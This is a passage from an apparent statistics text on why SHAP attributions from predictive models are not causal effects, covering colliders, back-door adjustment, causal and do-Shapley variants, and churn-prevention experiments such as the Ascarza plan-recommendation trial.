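Controlling for usage improves the estimate for ad spend. Usage influences both ad spend and renewal, so it is a confounder and the analyst should control for it. Controlling for interactions ruins the estimate for sales calls because interactions are a result of those calls, and controlling for them removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The two columns overlap heavily in both cases, and the overlap chart does not show whether the column to be controlled for is a confounder or an effect.

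In this simulation, the rule excludes five columns besides interactions, because all five are partly results of sales calls. Sales calls raise need, need influences usage, discounts and bug reports, and usage influences ad spend. To get the full effect of a call, the analyst should leave out all six columns and could keep only the economy and the time since the last upgrade as controls.

Whether to leave out a mediator depends on the question. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, studied how distance to the city's employment centres affects house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Homes further out cost more, and because no other feature in the data can change a home's distance from the centres, Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect of distance. But when they increased the distance in a random forest and kept the other features fixed, the predicted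 price fell. They suggest that the centre has drawbacks such as crime, which lower its prices, while people would pay more for a central home in an otherwise identical area. The total effect helps explain why suburbs are expensive, while the effect with other features fixed is more useful to a buyer comparing two similar areas.

Dillon and colleagues advise controlling for a feature when in doubt. They argue that an unnecessary control tends to hide or split a real effect, while a missing one tends to produce a false effect. This is sound for mediators, but controlling for a collider, a column that is the result of two separate causes, creates a false effect.

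Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example from medicine. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate he ate, plus 40 if he has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who does. Take two patients who both have a reading of 135. The first ate 100 grams, which explains a reading of 125, so his chance of having diabetes is about 0.3%. The second ate 20 grams, which explains only 93, and his chance is 99.9%. Among patients with the same reading, a big breakfast goes with a low risk of diabetes. A good model uses this, so SHAP gives a large breakfast a negative value, as if it protected people. (Martin and Haufe's remedy is one of the methods that build a causal graph into the Shapley calculation, which the next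 section covers.)

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, tested how colliders affect double machine learning. They simulated 1,000 observations with 100 columns, ten of which mattered, and set the true effect to 1. When the ten columns were ordinary confounders, double machine learning recovered the effect, while a simpler method that selected controls only by their link to the outcome was clearly biased.

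They then made the ten columns colliders. Each shared one hidden cause with the feature of interest and another with the outcome, but influenced neither. This time the simpler method did better. Double machine learning selects columns that predict the feature of interest, so it included these and created a false association. Hünermund and colleagues conclude that each control must be justified individually from knowledge of the subject, which is hard to do for the hundreds of columns companies often have.

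The overlap chart is therefore a weak guide to choosing controls. Dillon and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for somebody who doesn't know the causal graph, and for ad spend it does put usage and upgrades at the top. A more recent method, *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026), measures confounding directly. It estimates a treatment's effect by comparing customers who did and did not get it, first adjusting for some of the recorded columns and then for all of them. The difference between the two estimates is the bias left by adjusting for only some columns. The Shapley formula then divides the total bias among the columns according to how much adjusting for each one reduces it.

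Applied to a yes-or-no version of ad spend, this method should single out usage and upgrades. It couldn't correct the discount estimate, because it assumes that adjusting for every recorded column gives the true effect, and need isn't recorded.

### When a model's answer is a causal effect

Ordinary predictive models can recover a feature's causal effect when the feature is independent of every other cause, measured or unmeasured, as the economy is in this simulation. Dillon and colleagues note that features of interest are rarely independent in this way naturally, but they are when a company has set them at random.

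A weaker condition works for models that use the confounders correctly. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, a common chart that shows a model's average prediction when one feature has the same value for everybody and the others keep their recorded values. For a feature x_S and the remaining features X_C, it plots E[g(x_S, X_C)], where g is the model. Marginal SHAP uses the same average when only that feature is known. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's formula for the effect of setting a feature to x_S is also this average, with the true average outcome in place of the model's prediction:

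E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E over X_C of E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C]

The chart shows a feature's causal effect if the model is accurate and the remaining features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. None of the remaining features may be an effect of the charted feature. Together, they must also block every path between the charted feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the charted feature, such as a path through a shared cause. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the same condition. The data alone can't confirm either requirement, so Zhao and Hastie say that such charts can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace an experiment or a carefully designed study.

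In the subscription business, the economy and ad spend meet the criterion. Ad spend meets it because usage and upgrades block every path into it and nothing in the table is a result of it. Discounts and bug reports fail because the table doesn't include need, and sales calls fail because interactions, which result from them, are among the remaining features.

Ad spend meets the criterion and its SHAP values are still wrong, so the fault must lie in the model's accuracy. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, state precisely what accuracy would have to mean. They change one feature in the model's input, leave the others alone and average the change in the prediction. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, on four assumptions:

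- The table contains every direct cause of the outcome.
- No column is a result of the outcome.
- Causes never cancel out so neatly that a real link leaves no trace in the data.
- The model reproduces the true probabilities exactly.

The last assumption does not hold for ad spend. A model with the exact probabilities would not use ad spend, because it adds no information once usage and upgrades are known. XGBoost only approximates those probabilities and uses ad spend as a shortcut. More data should reduce this error. It won't help with bug reports and discounts, because even the exact probabilities depend on them as long as need is unobserved.

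Cheng and colleagues also prove that when a recorded column results from a hidden cause, as bug reports result from need, changing that column in the model alters the prediction. They accept the column as a suitable stand-in for the cause. This makes sense for their purpose of letting experts judge whether a model relies on sensible things, but a retention team would be mistaken to treat the column that way, since changing it in the real world does nothing. Cheng and colleagues also show that other columns can get nonzero effects by accident. If the hidden cause has no recorded stand-in, they advise against any causal reading.

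### Two studies with real data

Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, applied the same steps to product-line data from 2019 to 2024 from Lowe's, the home-improvement chain where both work. They reduced 64 columns to seven, trained tree-based models to predict sales, and computed SHAP values. XGBoost had the smallest error, 13.5% of average sales on validation data, but they based the causal analysis on a more transparent boosted model with an error of 23.6%.

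Some of the SHAP patterns made no business sense. Sales seemed to rise slightly with negative customer perception, and at first with the number of underperforming products. Seller unresponsiveness was the most important feature. In the overlap chart, it was close to negative perception, and both overlapped somewhat with out-of-stock items and underperforming products.

Gupta and Surendran then estimated the effect of unresponsiveness with double machine learning. When they controlled only for negative perception, unresponsiveness appeared to raise sales. When they also controlled for out-of-stock items and underperforming products, the estimated effect became negative, which they call the correct sign.

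The sign is the expected one, and it may well be correct. But here there is no program to check it against, so the expectation is the only evidence that the longer list of controls is better. If the first estimate had been negative, they might have stopped there. Unresponsiveness may also affect some of the controls. Customers who get no reply probably think less of the product, and an estimate that controls for perception would then miss that part of the harm.

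The seven columns were chosen by repeatedly deleting columns that had a correlation above 0.3 with another column. This makes SHAP values easier to read, because fewer features share the credit. But a confounder is usually correlated with the feature it confounds, so this rule also deletes the columns that double machine learning needs most.

*Prediction of bank credit customers churn based on machine learning* (Li and Yan, 2025) compared SHAP with a causal estimator across several features. The public dataset has 10,127 credit-card customers, of whom 1,627 left. XGBoost predicted which customers left with about 97% accuracy. The same three features ranked highest in all four versions of the model: the number of transactions in the past year, the total amount spent, and the revolving balance, which is the debt a customer carries over from month to month. Li and Yan then estimated the effects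 of nine features with the R-learner, a method related to double machine learning that also uses residuals.

Seven of the nine features had significant effects in the same direction as their SHAP values. The revolving balance, third in the SHAP ranking, had no significant effect (P = 0.449), and neither did the average share of the credit limit in use (P = 0.701). Li and Yan conclude that these two are only correlated with leaving, while the other seven cause it.

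Both halves of this conclusion could be wrong. The share of the limit in use is normally the balance divided by the limit. If the controls for the balance include both the share and the limit, the balance has hardly any independent variation left, as with ad spend, and the estimator could miss a real effect.

A hidden confounder may explain the effects of the seven significant features. For example, a customer who has decided to switch banks uses her card less, but the table doesn't record her decision. Fewer transactions would then be an early sign of leaving, like the falling bookings at the car wash, and adjusting for the recorded columns would not reveal this. Some of the other effects are hard to read as causal. More contacts with the bank raise the estimated risk of leaving, but the bank would be unlikely to keep more customers by refusing their calls. A higher total amount spent also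 raises the estimated risk, while a higher number of transactions lowers it. If both effects were causal, the bank should encourage many small purchases and discourage large ones.

The agreement between SHAP and the R-learner on seven directions is therefore weak evidence of causation. In the simulation, SHAP and double machine learning also agreed about discounts, but both were wrong because they omitted the same confounder.

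Importance scores can still help a company decide what to test. In *The challenges and dangers of causally interpreting machine learning models*, Greenwell and Schappler built a four-feature version of the subscription example for readers in retail that shows the same kinds of error. They also describe a consulting case from the statistician Richard De Veaux, in which a manufacturer with records of more than 90 variables wanted to know why its $30,000 metal ingots were cracking. A simple model trained on those records suggested which variables mattered most, and a small randomised experiment on those variables confirmed the cause.

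## Shapley values with a causal graph built in

Double machine learning estimates one feature's effect at a time. Another group of methods scores every feature in a single calculation, keeping SHAP's arithmetic and changing only how hidden features are filled in. These methods give the hidden features the values they would take if somebody set the known ones. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Maria, the loan applicant who lost her job and missed payments, can get different scores from the same model and records if the arrows are drawn differently.

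### Job loss or illness

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the expected score for a set S of known features as:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

We imagine setting the features in S to the applicant's values, let the hidden features change as they would in the world, and average the model's scores. We then apply the Shapley formula as before. In Janzing and colleagues' formula for marginal SHAP, the "do" applies only to the model's inputs, so setting some features doesn't change the others.

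The lender's model uses only missed payments. Half of the applicants have both job loss and missed payments, and the other half have neither. The expected score is therefore 0.5 when we know nothing about an applicant and 1 when we set missed payments to "yes", whatever the causal graph. The arrows in the graph affect only the expected score when we set job loss alone to "yes".

Suppose that job loss always causes missed payments. Setting job loss to "yes" for all applicants would make them all miss payments and raise the average score to 1. Job loss adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The same is true of missed payments, so each gets the average, 0.25.

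Now suppose that an illness causes both job loss and missed payments, and that job loss has no effect on payments. Setting job loss to "yes" for everyone doesn't change who is ill, so half of the applicants still miss payments and the average score stays at 0.5. Job loss adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and missed payments gets 0.5.

These are the two answers that conditional and marginal SHAP gave for Maria. In this example, choosing between them means choosing a graph. The true answer could also lie between the two. Let p be the share of all applicants who would miss payments if they lost their jobs. Job loss then gets (p − 0.5)/2, so a p of 0.8 would give it 0.15. But the lender can't estimate p from its records, because everyone in them who lost a job also missed payments.

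The same calculation separates direct from indirect effects. When job loss causes missed payments, the 0.25 attributed to job loss is entirely indirect because the model never uses the job column, while the 0.25 attributed to missed payments is entirely direct. Marginal SHAP values can include only direct effects.

Heskes and colleagues tested causal Shapley values on an XGBoost model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, which both had temperatures of about 13 degrees and had predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature, and so explained the two days differently. The graph is easy to defend here because season affects weather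 and not the reverse, but causal directions are rarely this obvious in company data.

### Putting causes before effects

An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), changes the orders in which SHAP reveals features. Ordinary SHAP treats all orders equally, so it must give equal credit to two features that carry the same information. *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops this symmetry requirement and keeps only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. It fills in hidden features as conditional SHAP does.

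If job loss causes missed payments, only the order with job loss first is left, so job loss gets the full 0.5 and missed payments gets nothing. If illness causes both, neither feature causes the other, so both orders count. Conditional SHAP then gives each feature 0.25, even though setting job loss would change nothing. Heskes and colleagues criticise the method for this. The table adds a third graph, in which missed payments lead to job loss, perhaps because employers check credit records.

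| Graph | Causal Shapley: job loss | Causal Shapley: missed payments | Asymmetric: job loss | Asymmetric: missed payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss causes missed payments | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments cause job loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Illness causes both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Frye and colleagues tested their method on census records, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and imposed no other order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses. They attribute about 3% of accuracy to sex. The model is right 85% of the time, and always guessing the more common income bracket would be right 76% of the time. An auditor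 looking for discrimination would want to know how much sex contributes, which ordinary SHAP mostly hides.

Dropping symmetry also makes the scores fragile. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets 0.25. Adding an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other changes neither the data nor the model, but it changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5. Causal Shapley values stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer them when the analyst isn't sure whether an arrow belongs in the graph.

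Having fewer orders can make the calculation easier. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) show that exact asymmetric values take polynomial time in some settings where ordinary SHAP probably has no fast exact method.

### Credit on the arrows

Causal Shapley values have a different weakness in that adding a column can change the credit other features get. Suppose job loss leads to an overdrawn account, which leads to missed payments, and the lender starts recording overdrafts. Setting any one of the three features to "yes" guarantees a score of 1, so each gets a third of 0.5, or about 0.17. The credit for job loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0.17, although its effect is the same and the model still uses only missed payments.

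In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to this splitting and give credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features. An arrow's credit is the change in the output when the arrow starts carrying the applicant's value of its cause instead of the background value, averaged over the permitted orders. For Maria, the arrows from job loss to missed payments and from missed payments to the score each get 0.5. With overdrafts in the graph, each of the three arrows along the path gets 0.5. The credits on a path are not meant to be added, because they describe the same half point at successive stages.

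Wang and colleagues trained XGBoost on the health records of the 9,932 Americans from the earlier mortality example. For one woman, the attribution to age was 0.10 with marginal SHAP, 0.16 with asymmetric Shapley values and −0.26 with conditional SHAP, as if being older protected her. The negative value came from orders that add her magnesium level before her age. Her magnesium level suggested that she was older than she was, so adding her real age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow showed a direct effect of age and another through blood pressure.

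Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on linear models, where the correct direct and indirect effects follow from the coefficients. Shapley Flow had no error on either. On the health data, marginal SHAP was exact for direct effects but had an average error of 0.8 for indirect ones, while asymmetric values had average errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. Wang and colleagues call this a sanity check, which is fair because Shapley Flow used the same graph that defined the correct answers. They describe their graph of the health data as an oversimplification for illustration.

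### Who supplies the graph

Frye and colleagues concede that a full causal graph is rarely available for data with hundreds of columns, but say their method can use whatever is known, even a single cause that comes before everything else. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires slightly more. The user provides a rough order of groups of features and specifies whether the features in each group move together because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The software package *shapr* (2025), for R and Python, requires the same inputs.

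This makes the method practical, but a single setting can then decide the result. If a lender puts job loss and missed payments in one group, job loss gets a value of 0 under the "common cause" setting and 0.25 under "mutual influence". No test on the two columns could show which setting is right.

Wang and colleagues, whose method needs a complete causal graph, argue that methods without one still make causal assumptions. Marginal SHAP, for instance, is equivalent to using a graph in which no feature affects any other. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the written graph may still be wrong, and readers may trust a chart with arrows more than they should.

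### Learning the graph from the records

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the problem by learning the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line if the two are independent, either outright or with some other variables held fixed. Then it looks for colliders. If A and B are both linked to C but not to each other, and C was not among the variables held fixed when the line between A and B was removed, both arrows must point into C.

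Their main test uses simulated patients. Lung cancer risk is 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise, and coffee drinking is 2 × smoking + stress + noise. Coffee has no effect on risk, but a predictive model may use it because it carries information about smoking and stress. The PC algorithm recovered the right graph from this data.

The method then computes Shapley values with a "do" rule like that of Heskes and colleagues and adjusts them in two steps:

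1. It estimates each feature's total effect on the outcome, by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along each path and adding up the paths. It multiplies the feature's Shapley value by its share of the total size of these effects. Coffee has no path to cancer, so its share is zero.
2. It rescales all the values so that they again add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

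Causal SHAP gave coffee 0, while ordinary SHAP with independent features gave it 1.82. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35 and stress 0.26, close to the reference values of 5.22 and 0.25, which came from running SHAP with only those two features. Ordinary SHAP gave smoking 3.95. Ng and colleagues report root-mean-square errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 1.6357 for ordinary SHAP, but these figures match the sums of the squared errors. The root-mean-square errors are about 0.09 and 0.90, so Causal SHAP is still clearly more accurate. It was also the closest method in a second simulation, though it gave sleep 2.24 instead of 3.64.

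The zero for coffee describes coffee's effect on cancer, not whether the model uses coffee. Suppose the model does use it, and two patients differ only in how much coffee they drink. Their predictions differ because of coffee, but the rescaling assigns the whole difference to smoking and stress, so an engineer checking whether the model relies on coffee would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

The rescaling can also reverse the signs of the scores when features have Shapley values of opposite sign. For example, two features might have Shapley values of 1.0 and −0.5, which add up to 0.5, and effect shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted values are then 0.30 and −0.35, which add up to −0.05. To get back to 0.5, the method multiplies both by −10, which gives −3 and +3.5. Ng and colleagues prove SHAP's consistency condition for the values before rescaling and say that it carries over. It doesn't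 in this case, because raising the first feature's Shapley value from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers its final score from −3 to −9.9.

On real data they used random forests and two medical datasets, one on irritable bowel syndrome with 368 patients and one on colorectal cancer with 22,901 records. They gave the model the features one by one, in order of importance, and measured how well it separated patients with and without the disease, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the bowel data and 0.6271 on the cancer data. The best of the other methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263, which makes the results ties, since the standard deviations over five runs were around 0.02. Features that predict the disease well also raise the score whether or not they cause it.

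For Maria, learning the graph would not help. The PC algorithm would keep the line between job loss and missed payments, but it could not determine the arrow's direction, because two features are too few to form a collider. The graph would also leave out the illness, because the algorithm assumes that no hidden variable influences two recorded ones. The simulated subscription business breaks that assumption too, because need is hidden. Bug reports and renewal stay associated whatever visible columns the algorithm holds fixed, so it would most likely keep a line between them, and bug reports would get credit as a cause. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables to future work, using a related algorithm called FCI that allows for them. They also plan to combine several possible graphs.

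### The large breakfast again

In the diabetes example from the previous section, SHAP gave a large breakfast a negative value, based on an association that appears only among patients with the same glucose reading. Martin and Haufe introduced causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, in February 2026 to remove such associations. The importance of feature X_j in the context of a set S of other features is:

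E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The analyst observes the feature under study and sets the others. If she sets the glucose reading by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate gives her no information about the disease, and breakfast gets an importance of exactly 0. The glucose reading remains important, and becomes more important when she knows about breakfast, because she can then subtract the part of the reading that came from food.

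Martin and Haufe ran three further tests, mostly with XGBoost:

- In a simulation where body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, SHAP gave a high BMI a negative value, since BMI and diabetes both raise the blood-sugar measurements. With cc-Shapley the value was positive.
- In 3,000 random linear models with eight features, they compared one feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient alongside a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it moved the coefficient a long way, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. Here an algorithm learned the graphs, from data that met its assumptions.
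- In measurements of eight proteins in human cells, with a published causal graph, SHAP gave negative values to many cells with a high level of the protein P38 when predicting another protein, PKA. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the association that each protein has with PKA on its own.

Nobody knows the correct importances in the protein test, so the scores can only be checked against each protein's own association. The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context, and 20 features give more than ten million combinations. The scores don't add up to the prediction, so a lender could not use them to divide up a single applicant's score.

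Martin and Haufe assume a known graph without hidden confounders, and say that getting a valid one usually takes expert knowledge. Even with the right graph, cc-Shapley does not measure causal effects, because it by design keeps non-causal associations between the feature under study and the outcome. Without them, the glucose reading would get no credit for revealing diabetes. A bug report would likewise keep its credit for revealing that a subscriber needs the product.

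### A cause of the prediction or of the outcome

Suppose the software company drew the true graph of its business and computed causal Shapley values for its renewal model. Setting bug reports to three changes no other column but raises the model's prediction, so bug reports would get a positive causal Shapley value despite having no effect on renewal. The yes-or-no answers about hidden causes don't help, because they concern causes shared by the features, whereas need affects both a feature and the outcome. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, gives the same warning about models that use a variable with no direct effect on the outcome.

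In 2022, Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley, a variant that replaces the model's score with the outcome itself, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. The breakfast example shows how much difference this makes.

| Method | What it explains | Glucose reading | Large breakfast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal Shapley values | the model's prediction | positive | negative |
| do-Shapley | what causes diabetes | 0 | 0 |
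| cc-Shapley | what reveals diabetes | positive | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The model lowers its prediction for a patient who ate a lot, neither feature causes diabetes, and only the reading indicates diabetes. A retention team wants the kind of answer in the do-Shapley row because the team hopes to change the outcome.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) makes do-Shapley easier to compute. Earlier versions needed a separate formula and separate models for each set of features. The new method trains one simulator of the whole graph, which generates each variable from its causes, and then sets features to chosen values inside it. In 30 repetitions on simulated data, flexible simulators came close to the true values and a linear one did badly. Marginal SHAP was far off, as expected, because it measures something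 else. However, the simulators had the correct graph, and Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in it.

Do-Shapley allows hidden confounders as long as the graph and the records determine every effect the calculation needs. With eight features, that could mean checking 255 sets. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove that checking the eight features one at a time is enough. They also speed up the calculation by skipping redundant sets. In Maria's case, for example, once somebody has set missed payments, setting job loss as well can't change anything.

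For the subscription business, the check would fail on discounts, because hidden need confounds them and many different effects fit the same data. An analyst who includes need in the graph would learn that she can't compute the scores, which is more useful than a chart with a wrong bar. If she leaves need out, the check passes and the discount gets a wrong value with no warning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) still lists the interaction between attribution and confounding as an open question.

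Even correct do-Shapley values describe averages. Suppose people whose features were set to Maria's values would leave 700 euros of a loan unpaid on average, against 300 for all applicants. The do-Shapley values divide the difference of 400 euros among her features. If Maria repays everything, she is 300 euros below average, but her features' values still add up to +400. Parafita and colleagues show that, if the noise simply adds to the outcome and no hidden cause affects it, the remaining −700 euros belongs to a noise term. The total is then −300, as it should be, but the noise term only shows that Maria did better than people like her, not why.

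## Customer retention: offers chosen from SHAP values and offers tested in experiments

A retention team has a churn model, a SHAP explanation for each customer and a list of possible offers, but rarely a causal graph. Some analysts use a lookup table to match each customer to an offer, based on the features that contributed most to their score.

### From attributions to offers

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* describes such a table for phone companies. Its author, Sandeep Gaddamwar, trained four models on IBM's public Telco dataset of 7,043 subscribers, 26.5% of whom left. For each subscriber, the proposed software takes the three features with the largest attributions and looks them up in a table that marketing staff maintain. A retention specialist then sees the subscriber's risk tier, the three reasons in plain language and a recommended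 offer. The last column of the table below, which is not in the proposal, lists what must be true for each offer to keep a customer.

| Reason | Offer | Causal assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short tenure and a monthly contract | Annual contract at a discount | A contract makes people stay, and people who would otherwise leave will sign one |
| Payment by electronic check | Reward for switching to automatic payment | The way people pay affects whether they stay |
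| No tech support | 60 days of free tech support | People leave because they lack support, and a trial is enough to change that |
| Fibre internet and high charges | Service check and a bill credit | Fibre customers leave because of the price or the quality |

The contract assumption is the most plausible. In the data, 42.7% of subscribers on monthly contracts left, compared with 11.3% on one-year contracts and 2.8% on two-year contracts. Part of this gap must be causal, because a contract makes leaving expensive. But people choose their own contracts, and someone already considering a rival will choose a monthly one. Suppose the company offers annual contracts to 1,000 monthly subscribers, 427 of whom would otherwise leave. If 200 accept and 20 of those were going to leave, the company saves at most 20 customers and gives a discount to 180 who would have stayed anyway.

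No offer can change a customer's tenure, and tenure may not cause churn. If half of all new customers are restless and leave at 10% a month, while the other half are settled and leave at 1% a month, 5.5% of the whole group leaves in the first month. After two years, most of the restless customers have gone and the monthly rate is down to 1.8%, although no customer has become more loyal. A churn model trained on these customers would correctly give short tenure a large attribution.

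The entry for electronic checks has the weakest support. Of the subscribers who paid this way, 45.3% left, compared with 15.2% of those who paid automatically by credit card. Gaddamwar writes that automatic payment "independently reduces subsequent churn risk", but elsewhere suggests that people who pay by electronic check are less engaged with the company. If so, rewarding them for changing their payment method would not make them more engaged. The records are also consistent with automatic payment itself reducing churn, because people may keep paying for a service they have stopped thinking about.

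Tech support has a similar problem. Subscribers who pay for extra services may already be more committed, in which case giving the service away won't make others equally committed. A free trial also differs from the support in the data, which subscribers chose and paid for.

The SHAP values behind the table come from a logistic regression, not from boosted trees. The logistic regression scored 0.841 at ranking leavers above stayers, XGBoost 0.837 and LightGBM 0.831, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In cross-validation, the top three of the four models were tied. A linear model gives every subscriber who pays by electronic check the same attribution for it, so the lookup is close to a fixed rule about that column. Boosted trees could rank the same subscriber's features differently and trigger a different offer, even though they predict about as well.

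Correlated features add to the problem. For the subscriber scored at 0.941, short tenure raised the predicted risk while low total charges lowered it. Total charges are roughly tenure multiplied by the monthly bill, so these opposing effects both partly reflect how recently the subscriber joined.

Gaddamwar projects that the system would preserve $199,000 to $319,000 of revenue per campaign. The calculation starts with the 1,408 subscribers at highest predicted risk, of whom about 937 would leave without an offer. It assumes that 25% to 40% of those 937 accept an offer and stay, that each is worth $850, and that no offer drives anyone away. It does not subtract the cost of the offers, including any made to the other 471 subscribers, who would have stayed anyway. Gaddamwar calls the figures illustrative.

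The proposal warns that the attributions are "associational, not causal", although it also calls contract terms the most powerful intervention available. Its remedy is to hold back a control group, compare retention with and without each offer, and have staff update the table with the results. This would work if the company draws the control group at random from the customers who qualify for the same offer. To find out whether a different offer would do better, the company would also have to give some customers an offer that the table doesn't recommend for them.

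Mismar, Saleh and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention*. They trained XGBoost on about 800 features from an operator with tens of millions of prepaid subscribers and turned the SHAP values into sentences such as "Subscribers with lower maximum subscriber tenure (in days) tend to have higher churn risk." They state that these sentences describe predictions and that retention advice requires an analysis of treatment effects.

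### A recommendation that drove customers away

Earlier studies had found that phone customers who spend beyond their plan's allowance are more likely to leave, so overspending is the kind of feature a lookup table would include. The obvious remedy is to recommend a plan that would cost them less. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) tested this remedy with a South American mobile operator.

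The customers paid for a fixed amount of credit each month and got a bonus on top. When the credit ran out, they bought more without a bonus. Everyone in the trial would have saved money on a larger plan in each of the previous three months. The researchers randomly assigned 64,147 customers to two groups. The operator phoned 54,089 of them to recommend a larger plan, offering $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they upgraded, and did not call the other 10,058.

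Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to a call left, compared with 6.4% of the others. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a standard error of 0.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The campaign therefore caused roughly 1,900 customers to leave, more than twice the 828 who accepted the offer. A pilot with 5,000 customers in each group would have been large enough to detect the effect and would have lost the operator about 180 customers.

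The trial measured the effect of recommending a plan, not the effect of being on a better one. Customers on a suitable plan may well be happier, but the company can only suggest a plan, and 1.5% of the people in the calling group accepted. A lookup table that picks offers from SHAP values doesn't account for whether customers accept them. Even if a feature does cause churn, the offer also has to change that feature without doing harm in some other way.

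Comparing only the customers who accepted the offer with the control group would be misleading, because customers chose whether to accept, and those who planned to leave had little reason to upgrade. Of those who accepted, 5.9% left, slightly below the 6.4% in the control group, so the campaign would appear to have worked. Of those who did not accept, 10.1% left.

Ascarza and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that many customers stay out of inertia, and a call about plans prompts them to look around. Consistent with this, 8.2% of the people who turned down the offer changed plans in the next three months, compared with 6.5% of the control group, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for who tends to accept. The researchers could not see whether the people who left had joined a competitor.

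Their other explanation is that the call drew attention to past overspending. They base this on the groups that reacted worst, customers with erratic or falling usage.

| Customers | Left, control group | Left, calling group | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady usage | 6.1% | 8.8% | +2.7 |
| Erratic usage | 6.7% | 11.5% | +4.8 |
| Rising usage | 6.6% | 9.0% | +2.4 |
| Falling usage | 6.3% | 10.9% | +4.6 |
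| Very erratic usage and high overspending | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 |
| Very steady usage and low overspending | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 |

The fall in the last row has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance, unlike the rise in the row above it.

Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the call did the most harm among people who were already at risk of leaving. The control group gives this little support, because erratic users there left at almost the same rate as steady users, and users with rising usage left at almost the same rate as those with falling usage. The link between usage and leaving appears mainly in the calling group, which makes up 84% of the sample. If a churn model is trained on customers who have been through campaigns, its predictions and SHAP values therefore combine the tendency to leave with the tendency to react badly to a call.

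The researchers tested whether any contact would have had the same effect by examining another of the operator's campaigns, one similar to the contract offer in Gaddamwar's table. The operator texted customers on monthly bills, offering a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Only 1.2% accepted. Of those who didn't, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a random control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

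Acceptance in both campaigns was far below the 25% to 40% that Gaddamwar assumes. That assumption covers only customers who are about to leave. They may be more open to a discount than the average customer, but they may also have already decided to leave.

### Calls that kept customers

Proactive calls can also work. *Target the ego or target the group*, by Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, reports a trial with a company that sells bundles of television, internet and telephone service to more than a million households. Every month for eight months, the researchers used a churn model to find households likely to leave, then randomly chose which ones the call centre would try to reach. The model's most important features included tenure, the time left on the contract and how much more the household paid than a competitor would charge.

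The callers began with a satisfaction survey. If a household seemed content, they explained why its contract was a good fit and ended the call. If it seemed likely to leave, they offered a reduced service at a lower price, $3 off the monthly bill or $7 off.

Of the households that the company did not put on its calling list, 17.2% had left by January 2016, about one to one and a half years later. Putting households on the list cut that share by 1.9 percentage points. The call centre reached 51% of the households on the list and made an offer to 34%. If being on the list had no effect on the households that the call centre did not reach, the calls made the others about 3.7 percentage points less likely to leave. Being on the list raised a household's estimated long-term value by 2.1%, after allowing for the lower bills.

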